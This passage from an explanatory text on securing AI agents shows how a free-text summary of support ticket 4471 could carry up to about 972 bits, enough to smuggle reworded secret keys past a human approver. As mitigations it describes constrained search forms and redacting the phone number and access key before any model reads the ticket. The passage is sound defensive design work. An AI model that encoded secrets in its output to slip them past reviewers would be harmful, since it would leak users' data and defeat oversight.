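A limit on capacity doesn't help much either. The two-sentence summary of ticket 4471 quoted earlier has 148 characters. With 95 printable characters to choose from at each position, a text of that length can carry up to

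$$148 \times \log_2 95 \approx 972 \text{ bits},$$

which is enough for seven 128-bit keys. Ordinary sentences carry far less, but a guarantee has to cover every text that the agent could write. Nobody can approve all useful summaries in advance, and a person who approves them one at a time may miss a reworded secret.

The problem arises only when a summary goes to someone who isn't allowed to read the source. Priya may read ticket 4471, so the agent can summarise it for her without a special release. For a public web search, the application can replace free text with a form. If the agent chooses one of ten product names and one of 40 error codes, there are 400 possible searches. Each search carries at most 8.65 bits, counting refusal as one more possible outcome.

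When an outsider needs a written summary, the application can remove the phone number and the access key before any model reads the ticket. The summary then can't reveal either value in any form, unless the model can get the value from somewhere else. It can still reveal anything the application left in, such as the fact that a customer's export is failing.
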